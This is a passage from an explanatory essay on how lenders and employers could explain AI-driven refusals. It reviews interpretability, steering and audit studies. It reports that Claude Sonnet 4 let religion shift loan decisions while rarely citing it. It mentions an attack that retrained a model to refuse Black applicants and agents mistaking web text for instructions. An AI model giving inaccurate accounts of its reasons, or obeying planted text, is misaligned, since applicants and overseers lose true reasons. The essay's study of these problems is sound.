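The result that matters most for Ana is that, when résumés had no names, the models favoured candidates who listed an alumni group from a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, over those who listed one from a college such as Georgetown. An internal edit built from explicit signals of race reduced this gap too. To hide Ana's sex by rewriting her file, a tester would have to find every clue, from her first name to a payment for maternity clothes. A single internal edit might cover them all. However, Karvonen and Marks did not test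 pregnancy, so nobody knows whether such an edit would remove the effect of her son's birth.

### Does a model represent race in the same way everywhere?

An auditor would like to locate a model's representation of race once and reuse the result. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested this on two small open models, using invented university applicants. Each applicant had a grade average, a number of clubs, a number of recommendation letters and a name that suggested a race. Google's Gemma 2B admitted 62% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants. Telling the model not to discriminate widened the gap.

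The researchers looked for a part of the activation that, when swapped between two applicants, had the same effect as swapping their names. The best match for admissions gave the right answer in 85% of tests. When they replaced this part with its average across races, their measure of unequal treatment fell by 58%. The edit also reversed the gap in admission rates, to 63% for Black applicants and 57.5% for White applicants.

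The representation from admissions also cut unequal treatment in hiring by 63%. It failed when the researchers presented the same admissions data as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. The edited model then rejected almost everyone, and the admission rate fell from 41% to 4%. When the application stated the person's race, the representation had no clear benefit over averaging the whole activation.

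Karvonen and Marks had more success than Nguyen and Tan in carrying an edit from invented scenarios to real résumés. This may be because they used larger models and edited every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token. Until someone settles this, a lender that changes its prompt's layout should assume it has to repeat the internal tests.

### Mortgages, and what steering proves

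The experiment closest to Ana's loan is in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), by two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity. They created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. Gemma-3-12B approved 27.1% of the applications with typically Black names and 27.3% of those with typically White names, and its decisions differed in only 22 pairs. Yet the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer until just before the last layer.

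The researchers added multiples of this difference to the model's activations for 32 approved applicants with typically White names. Adding 40 times the difference in the middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Differences between names typical of the same race had much less effect, so unfamiliar words alone don't explain the result. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction for refused applicants with typically Black names rarely produced an approval. In a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, decisions changed most easily for applicants with typically Black names.

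These results show that the model can make decisions based on race, but not that it did so for any of the 1,500 pairs. The hidden difference hardly affected approvals at its normal size, and Tripathy and Buckmann treat it mainly as a weakness that a later change could expose. They support this with a deliberate attack in which retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's 12 billion parameters made it refuse applicants with typically Black names. The attack is a good reason to retest a model after every update, but it gives little reason to tell an applicant that race affected a past decision.

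Other work in finance has the same limit. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) labels a sparse autoencoder's features with economic concepts and changes their strength, for example to make simulated investors more cautious. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) uses the same technique to alter a model's output on credit risk. If a lender strengthened "financial distress" and the model began to refuse Ana, the lender would learn that the concept can cause refusals. To learn whether it caused her original refusal, the lender would have to remove the concept at the strength it had when the model processed her file, and see whether the model still refused her.

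### What each duty would require

| Duty | What internal evidence would have to show | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| State the principal reasons | Which facts in the file counted most against the applicant | Changing a concept alters a credit-risk output |
| Omit no principal reason | That no other fact counted as much | None |
| Describe the logic involved | A principle the model applies across applicants | A race representation that two tasks share |
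| State the AI system's role | Nothing, because the deployer's records show it | Not needed |
| Use no prohibited basis | That race, sex and similar facts did not affect the decision | Edits that keep measured gaps below 2.5 points |

To state the principal reasons for a refusal, the lender has to connect internal features to facts about the applicant. Suppose suppressing a feature labelled "unstable income" reverses Ana's refusal. The feature might have responded to her seven months without a job, to irregular deposits or to her five months in the current job. Regulation B requires the lender to state the factor it actually considered. To find it, the analyst would have to either trace the feature back to the file or change each fact and run the model again. Changing the facts takes less work and answers the legal question more directly.

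Proving that a notice omits no principal reason is even harder. Suppose the model's internal support for "decline" totals 100 units, and the analyst traces 25 to the employment gap, 20 to card balances and 15 to the missed payment. The remaining 40 could all come from one factor, which would then be the main reason.

A more complete reconstruction can still omit a reason larger than the missed payment. Suppose the analyst finds more of the support and only 5 units remain. That is a net figure, so the birth of Ana's son could have added 30 units and her return to work could have removed 25. The account would then seem 95% complete but omit the largest reason for the refusal. To certify that it has omitted nothing, the lender needs a limit on the size of each missing contribution, which a good overall fit does not provide.

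### The logic involved, and the system's role

Internal evidence could be most valuable for meeting the European duty to explain the principles actually applied. An internal feature might show whether the model took Ana's gap as a sign of lower income or of future absences, which re-running the model does not settle. But before calling that connection a principle, the bank would need to find it in many applicants' files, and two competent analysts would each need to find it.

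The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation, including the system's general logic. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often analysts would agree on an explanation. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small, a very small model by current standards, does the simple task of working out which of two people named in a sentence receives something. Mahale searched for the circuit, the set of internal connections responsible for this behaviour, under thousands of combinations of settings taken from published tools. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file.

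Of the analyses, 7,561 produced a statement. Two of these statements picked at random differ 73% of the time. The most common statement traced the behaviour mainly to the model's early layers, and the second most common traced it to the late ones. Requiring everyone to use the same measure of success reduced the disagreement only to 59%.

Mahale also generated statements for the person affected, who may not care which layers a model used. These statements put the relevant part of the input first. Even in the simplest version, with only two possible statements, about 40% of pairs of analyses gave different statements. Mahale proposes that a provider should file such a statement only if a large share of defensible analyses support it, with 80% as the loosest threshold. In the simplest version, the share was 73%.

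The study covers one model and one task, and much of the disagreement came from circuits of very different sizes. When size was held fixed and left out of the statement, 27% of pairs still differed. Pairs of random circuits of the same size differed more often, so the study's circuits contained some information. A bank could use Mahale's threshold in its own tests whatever the figure is for larger models.

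An employer can state the AI system's role in a decision without evidence from inside the model. To explain to Ana how a language model's rating of 41 for her job application affected the outcome, the employer needs to know when the recruiter saw the rating and what the recruiter did next. Even a perfect map of the model would not show, for example, whether the recruiter opened her CV. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes an auditable record that would cover the recruiter's part, running from the source data through the model's recommendation to the decision and its effect. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists gaps in the audit trail among the governance failures of AI agents, because they prevent a later investigation.

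### Showing that no prohibited basis was used

Shanklin and colleagues note that the 2026 change to Regulation B kept the ban on treating people differently on a prohibited basis. A US lender therefore still needs to know whether race or sex drove a particular decision.

An internal test can give good evidence that a prohibited basis mattered. Suppose the lender neutralises the direction for sex, and the refusal rate for Ana's file falls from 70% to 45%. If equally large edits in unrelated directions leave the rate at about 70%, her sex probably affected the decision.

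If the rate stays at 70%, the evidence is weaker. The direction may capture only part of how the model represents sex, or the model may have reacted to the birth through a different representation. Tripathy and Buckmann searched four layers with sparse autoencoders and found no features that clearly stood for race, but their steering experiments showed that the model did contain this information. A lender that relied on the autoencoders alone would have missed it.

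The law forbids using race or sex against the applicant, so the lender should also not treat a model's representation of either as a violation in itself. A model needs some representation of sex to interpret the sentence "she returned from maternity leave".

### Accurate, but of no use to Ana

Even if researchers overcame all these problems and could describe Ana's refusal exactly, she could not check the description, dispute it or act on it. It might list the strengths of 60 internal features at 14 layers and show that their weighted sum favoured "decline". The CJEU has already ruled that a complex formula does not suffice as an explanation, and this description would be even less useful to her.

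Some representations may not have a short description. In Gemma 2B, the part of the activation that Nguyen and Tan linked to race had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions. Labeling it "race" does not explain what each dimension does or whether some of them also carry other information.

Somebody therefore has to put the internal account into words, and each step can introduce an error. The analyst labels a feature "absence for childcare", the lender turns this into "employment history", and Ana concludes that she should wait a year before applying again. The notice could mislead her even if the original measurement were perfect. The lender would have to test the wording it sends her, for example by checking whether another year in the job would change the result.

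### Checking reasons, auditing models and giving evidence

Internal evidence is more promising for checking a reason the lender already has than for producing one. If the model's stated reason is "gap in employment", the lender can neutralise the direction for sex and see whether the refusal rate changes. This check is most useful when the file contains many clues to the same fact and the lender can't be sure of removing them all.

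Auditing a whole model is easier than explaining one refusal, because the auditor can average over thousands of applications and doesn't need to trace any of them completely. The auditor can also choose to test one suspicion, such as that the model penalises career breaks after a birth, without listing every other factor that affects its decisions.

In court, both sides could hire experts, and Mahale's results suggest that the experts might reach different conclusions from the same model. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in research, in which two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism until a third found both partly right. A court should give more weight to an internal finding if it predicts something that anyone can check from outside the model, such as a higher refusal rate for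 letters that mention a birth. Górski points out that knowing a model discriminates can serve as an argument in later proceedings. For that purpose, an applicant needs a clear comparison more than a description of the mechanism.

Some writers doubt that internal evidence is ready for compliance work. Mahale concludes that circuit evidence, as researchers now produce it, falls short of the standard expected of an official filing. Lan and colleagues credit the field with important insights, but add that it has no accepted procedure for certifying a finding, and warn against relying on any audit system without first testing it in practice. Practice in finance also lags behind. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025) reviews the methods in use, which include LIME and SHAP, both of which work from outside the model.

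Tripathy and Buckmann take the opposite view on audits, proposing that regulators could require suppliers to show that adding a demographic difference to a model's activations does not systematically change its decisions. This test seems too strict as a pass mark, because a model that treats every real applicant alike could still fail it, but it is reasonable as a warning that prompts further tests.

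The sceptics are right to exclude internal evidence from notices and official filings, where a lender has to vouch for a specific and complete statement. But it should be allowed in audits, since Karvonen and Marks found that an edit to a model's internals worked where instructions had failed. An auditor should still start with ordinary re-runs of the model, which can reveal a good deal on their own.

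Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search of this kind. A language model reads a few applications and suggests facts that might matter. The system then creates pairs of applications with and without each fact, and looks for facts that change the tested model's decisions but rarely appear in its stated reasons. On 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence said they belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, it called the same debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one application and acceptable in the other.

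### Who could look inside a rented model

A lender can use Arcuschin and colleagues' search on a closed model because it requires only the model's answers. Every internal test requires access to the activations, and edits require the ability to change them. Karvonen and Marks could apply their edit only to open-weight models. They tested the commercial models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from outside and found gaps of 6 to 9 points that they could not correct internally.

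It would be simplest for the supplier to run the tests and give its customers the results. One analysis could then serve hundreds of lenders, most of which could not afford their own. But the supplier would be judging its own product, and a general certificate would not cover each lender's prompt. In one set of experiments, adding a company description was enough to bring back a gap, and in another, a bulleted list stopped an edit from working. Each lender would therefore have to send its actual prompt and documents for testing.

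An independent auditor could instead work on the supplier's computers under a confidentiality agreement, and take away the results but not the weights. The auditor would also need to confirm that the supplier had provided the right model, perhaps by running stored applications through it and comparing the probabilities with those recorded at the time. A regulator or court could appoint the auditor itself. In Europe this would fit the GDPR's procedure for trade secrets.

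Auditing a model in general raises fewer confidentiality problems than explaining why Ana was refused, because the auditor can use invented applicants. To explain her refusal, the expert would need her bank statements, the lender's prompt and the supplier's weights in the same place, and Ana, the lender and the supplier would each have confidential information to protect. The supplier would also need to have kept the version of the model that refused her.

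## Building the decision so that its reasons are known

A lender can use a language model for only part of the job, such as reading Ana's letter, and have a scorecard, a set of rules or a person make the decision. This avoids much of the work of explaining a decision made by the model.

The case for building decisions this way predates today's language models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected that an explanation which agrees with a complex model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. An interpretable model, such as a short scorecard, is its own explanation. Rudin also called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. When the data come in meaningful fields, simple and complex models often predict about equally well. Rudin therefore floated a ban on complex models in certain high-stakes decisions wherever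 an interpretable one performs as well. (Companies that sell complex lending models, such as Zest AI, dispute the claim about accuracy.)

Ana's credit file is divided into meaningful fields, but her letter is not. Rudin faced a similar problem when predicting failures in New York's electricity grid from messy records that included free-text repair tickets. The most accurate predictors were simple models with meaningful features, and the team constructed those features over several rounds of work. A language model can now do much of that work cheaply.

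| Design | What the model receives | What it returns | What decides | Where a judgement stays unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction and scoring | Ana's documents | Named facts | A scorecard | How the model arrived at a fact |
| Fixed concepts | Ana's documents | A score for each concept | A weighted sum | What a score really measures |
| Rule writing | Past cases | Proposed rules | A program that applies them | Why the lender has these rules |
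| Advice | Ana's documents | A recommendation | A person | How far the person relied on it |

### Extracting facts for a scorecard

Suppose the credit bureau has removed the other person's missed payment from Ana's file, so she scores 62 on the lender's original scorecard and passes by two points. The lender then adds a fifth item, which takes 25 points off applicants with an unstable income. A language model reads her documents and fills in the scorecard.

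| Item | What the model enters | Source | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances as a share of credit limits | 82% | Credit file | 20 |
| Missed payments in the past year | None | Credit file | 0 |
| Time in current job | Five months | Letter | 14 |
| Monthly income | 3,400 dollars | Bank statements | 4 |
| Unstable income | Yes | Letter and bank statements | 25 |

Ana now has 37 points, and the lender refuses her. The lender can accurately list "unstable income" first in its notice, because she lost the most points for that item and would have passed without it. Regulation B's commentary does not require the lender to explain why the item counted against her.

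The first four entries are facts that Ana can check against her own papers. The fifth is a judgement, and the notice doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have based it on the seven months without a job, the birth, or a refund in her bank statements that it misclassified as irregular pay. If it used the birth, the lender may have discriminated even though the arithmetic is correct. Scorecards had this weakness long before AI. Rudin mentions a system from 1928 that predicted which offenders would break the terms of their release. It gave points for being a "ne'er do well", so anyone could check the addition but not whether an offender deserved the label.

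The lender can use several checks to expose a label of this kind:

- Have the model quote the passage behind each entry. If it can quote only the sentence about the seven months, a reviewer will notice that the label concerns the past, while the bank statements show regular salary payments.
- Run the extraction again with a letter that gives a different reason for the gap. If the label usually disappears, the birth mattered.
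- Have people fill in the card for a random sample of files without seeing the model's entries. The lender can then compare the model's error rates for applicants who mention a birth and applicants who do not.
- Replace the label with something a program can count, such as the number of months with a salary payment in the past year. Ana's figure would be five.

A quotation shows that the text supports an entry, but not that the model relied on that text. The lender therefore still needs to re-run the extraction. Counting months removes most of the judgement, but the lender would then have to defend a measure that lowers the scores of many people who have taken parental leave.

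Plain errors also add up. If the model gets each of ten facts right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 18% of files will contain at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Ana could easily correct such an error if the lender showed her the completed card, but a US notice does not have to include it.

### Filling in a fixed set of concepts

A concept bottleneck model makes the labels part of the model itself. It works in two steps:

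y = f(g(x))

Here x is Ana's file. The first part, g, gives each concept on a fixed list a score between 0 and 1, and the second part, f, computes the decision y from those scores alone, usually as a weighted sum. A loan officer who thinks Ana's income is stable can change her score for "unstable income" from 0.9 to 0 and see at once whether the model would approve her. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes several versions for text, many of which use a language model to propose the list of concepts.

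A score can carry more information than the name of its concept suggests, which researchers call leakage. For example, the model might learn to give "unstable income" a score of 0.9 when an applicant mentions a birth and 0.8 for any other gap. The second part can then treat the two groups differently, although both appear on screen as "unstable income". *Chat-CBM* (2025) found that on one set of images, standard concept models classified accurately but did not respond properly when someone corrected their concepts. A lender can run the same test on loan files. It can also round every score to yes or no, which leaves less room for leakage.

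The labels used in training may also be wrong. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole and Passerini, 2025) found that labels from AI models that process images and text can differ considerably from experts' labels, depending on the task.

Concepts seem to help people most when anyone can see whether they apply. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 participants in total. In one, people sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate with the help of rather vague concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they told apart two species of sparrow by visible features such as a striped chest.

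| Support from the model | Emails sorted correctly | Sparrows identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

On average, adding concepts to the bare answer helped little. With the sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they had changed a concept and 79% when they had not. With the emails, changing a concept made no difference. In both experiments, more than a third of those who could change concepts never did. The participants were not loan officers, but "unstable income" is much more like "time pressure" in an email than a sparrow's striped chest, which is another reason to prefer facts that someone can count.

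### Writing rules for a program to apply

A lender can also avoid using the language model to assess applicants. The model analyzes past loans and proposes rules, the lender's staff accept or reject them, and an ordinary program applies them. Ana's refusal then has an exact reason, such as "card balances above 80% of limits and less than six months in current job". She will not learn why the lender adopted that rule, but the lender can test it on past applicants before using it, for instance to see how many more women than men it would exclude.

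Rules can have exceptions. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe a way of representing legal precedents with one rule for each side and a third that settles which prevails. For Ana, one rule might count a gap of more than six months against her, another might excuse a gap after a birth if the applicant has returned to work, and the third would give the excuse priority. She could then argue that the lender had overlooked the exception.

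In the experiments closest to this design, the language model writes questions and answers them for each case. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write ten yes-or-no questions and revise them over 15 rounds, using the cases it had got wrong. A logistic regression, here a weighted sum of the answers, made the decision. The researchers compared this with asking Claude Haiku 4.5 for a direct verdict.

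| Task | Ten questions and a weighted sum | Direct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk of home-equity borrowers | 69.0% | 50.7% |
| Emotion in online comments | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Topic of a news story | 81.3% | 89.7% |

The readable design lost 8.4 points on news topics, which the model could already classify well, and gained 18.3 on credit. The credit gain is less impressive than it looks because the regression had learned from 400 borrowers with known outcomes, while the model that gave direct verdicts was given no examples and called 81% of borrowers risky when only half were. The researchers also did not test a conventional credit model trained on the original figures. Current models are much stronger than Haiku 4.5, so their direct verdicts might well be better.

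Most of the credit questions concerned thresholds, such as whether a borrower had used more than 40% of their revolving credit. An ordinary program could answer these without risk of misreading. One question was about "recent illegal-trade activity", apparently a garbled description of late payments. The phrase would baffle Ana if it appeared in her notice, so somebody has to edit the rules as well as check them. Butler and colleagues warn that a lender must validate the model's answers separately from the accuracy of the final decision.

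*Rule Forest* (Griffin, Yin and colleagues, 2025) simplified the scoring further by giving every question the same weight. The task was to identify the 1.9% of startup founders whose companies became hugely successful. On a measure that rewards correct picks and, to a lesser extent, finding all the successes, the simple count of "yes" answers scored 0.097, learned weights scored 0.098, and the best direct verdict from a language model scored 0.088. These differences are within the margin of error, so using the readable scorecard did not measurably reduce accuracy. A second test used data on small loans to predict which ones would fail to attract funding. Learned weights did slightly better than equal weights on the full data but worse when failures were rarer. Neither task involved predicting whether a borrower would repay.

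Equal weights make it hard to pick out principal reasons. If Ana needs six "yes" answers out of eight and gets three, her five "no" answers count equally against her, so the lender would presumably have to list all five. Griffin and colleagues also counted every unclear answer as "no". A lender that did this would confuse missing information with bad information, while Upstart's notices distinguish the two.

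### Advising a person who decides

*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes a hypothetical bank where a model recommends approving or refusing each loan, and a loan officer with full authority considers circumstances such as a recent job change. This would suit Ana, provided the officer actually considers them.

The best evidence that people can use such advice well comes from courts. When a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check whether the claim meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) describes an assistant that recommends a finding on each requirement and quotes the evidence for it from the case file. In an experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. They caught most of its mistakes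 but accepted some that students without it would have avoided.

Worledge and colleagues chose quotations over an account of the model's reasoning because earlier research had found that free-form explanations make people rely more on wrong advice. Their tasks were mostly factual, such as finding the date of the last payment. Quotations are enough for such tasks, but not for deciding whether seven months without a job makes Ana a poor risk.

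The students had up to ten minutes per case. Staff at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements, or less than 20 seconds for each. Under that pressure, a reviewer may accept whatever the assistant recommends.

### When human review becomes a formality

Darapaneni and colleagues warn that having a person approve every decision turns into rubber-stamping when there are many to approve. Good AI advice can make this worse. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI's advice was of higher quality, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

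In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, reported on its contacts with more than 30 employers. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the ICO found that employers often relied solely on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), treats a decision as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean* adds that a human reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

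A nominal review also makes the explanation unreliable. If an officer declines Ana because the model recommended it and then looks for a reason in her file, "time in current job" may be true of her but have played no part in the decision. The actual reason would be the model's recommendation, which a notice is not allowed to give as the reason.

Darapaneni and colleagues list several remedies. The officer can record a judgement before seeing the recommendation, then write down reasons for either agreeing or disagreeing with it. The lender can limit officers' workload and audit a sample of the cases where they agreed with the model. A high rate of agreement proves little by itself, since the model's recommendations may be good. The lender could learn more by planting a few files with wrong recommendations and counting how many the officers catch.

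*Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which covers small-business loans, proposes accepting a model's output only when its measured uncertainty is low enough. This would give loan officers more time for doubtful cases, but nobody would catch mistakes in the outputs with low uncertainty.

### Records of what an agent did

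An agent can search the web, query databases and pass its results to other programs before anyone sees Ana's file. Syed and colleagues give a loan decision that nobody can audit as an example of a serious failure. They also describe two ways in which material from outside her application could affect it: the agent may carry information over from an earlier session, or it may mistake text on a web page for an instruction. To investigate either, the lender needs a record made at the time:

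- the exact documents and prompt, and anything the agent retrieved from its memory
- every tool call, with the request, the time and a copy of what came back, because web pages change
- the version of the model and its settings, and the version of any scorecard or rules
- the facts the agent extracted, with the passages it quoted
- each approval, including who gave it, what that person had seen, how long they took and what they changed

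If the agent found an article about layoffs at Ana's employer, the record would contain the article but would not show whether it led to the refusal. To test that, the lender would have to re-run the decision without the article. The time an officer spent on the file is more direct evidence of whether they reviewed it, since an officer who approved the decision after eight seconds could hardly have read a letter and three months of bank statements.

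### A justification instead of a cause

All these designs try to show what caused a decision, but Górski argues that applicants need the reasons that justify it. Philosophers distinguish how someone reached a conclusion (the context of discovery) from the reasons that support it (the context of justification). The parties to a case expect a judge to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them to the outcome, not to describe their own mental processes. Górski thinks a bank owes Ana the same, with reference to her circumstances, the law and the contract. A Polish court may not justify a judgment merely by saying that an expert had settled the matter, and on this view a bank should not justify a decision merely by citing a score.

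This approach gives people reasons they can use. Górski reports that when researchers showed lawyers passages that an explanation method had highlighted, the lawyers were unsure what to make of them. Ana can do more with "your repayments would take 40% of your income, and our limit is 35%" than with a list of attributions, because she can dispute the percentage or ask for a smaller loan.

The serious objection is that a justification written afterwards can conceal the real cause. If the model refused Ana because of the birth, a competent writer could still find legitimate-sounding reasons in her card balances. A language model could do this for every refusal, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that an unfounded credit rationale can be more persuasive than the correct one. Discrimination law is concerned with the real cause. Regulation B also requires lenders to give the factors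 they actually considered, and the CJEU requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, so a good argument for refusing Ana is not enough in either system.

A defender of justification could reply that judges' motives are hidden too, and that courts deal with this by reviewing the reasons judges give. A published reason also commits the lender to applying it to other applicants. If the lender approved others whose repayments would take 40% of their income, the justification fails, whatever happened inside the model. This reply is fair, but Ana cannot see other people's files, so she would depend on an authority to make the comparison.

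Górski accepts that language models can write convincing justifications that are false, and plans to support them with a layer of logical rules for the most common credit cases. If the rules only help the model write the justification, the model could still have refused Ana because of the birth. If the lender applies the rules first and they determine the outcome, the justification states the actual reason for the refusal, and Ana can dispute both the rule and the facts the lender fed into it.
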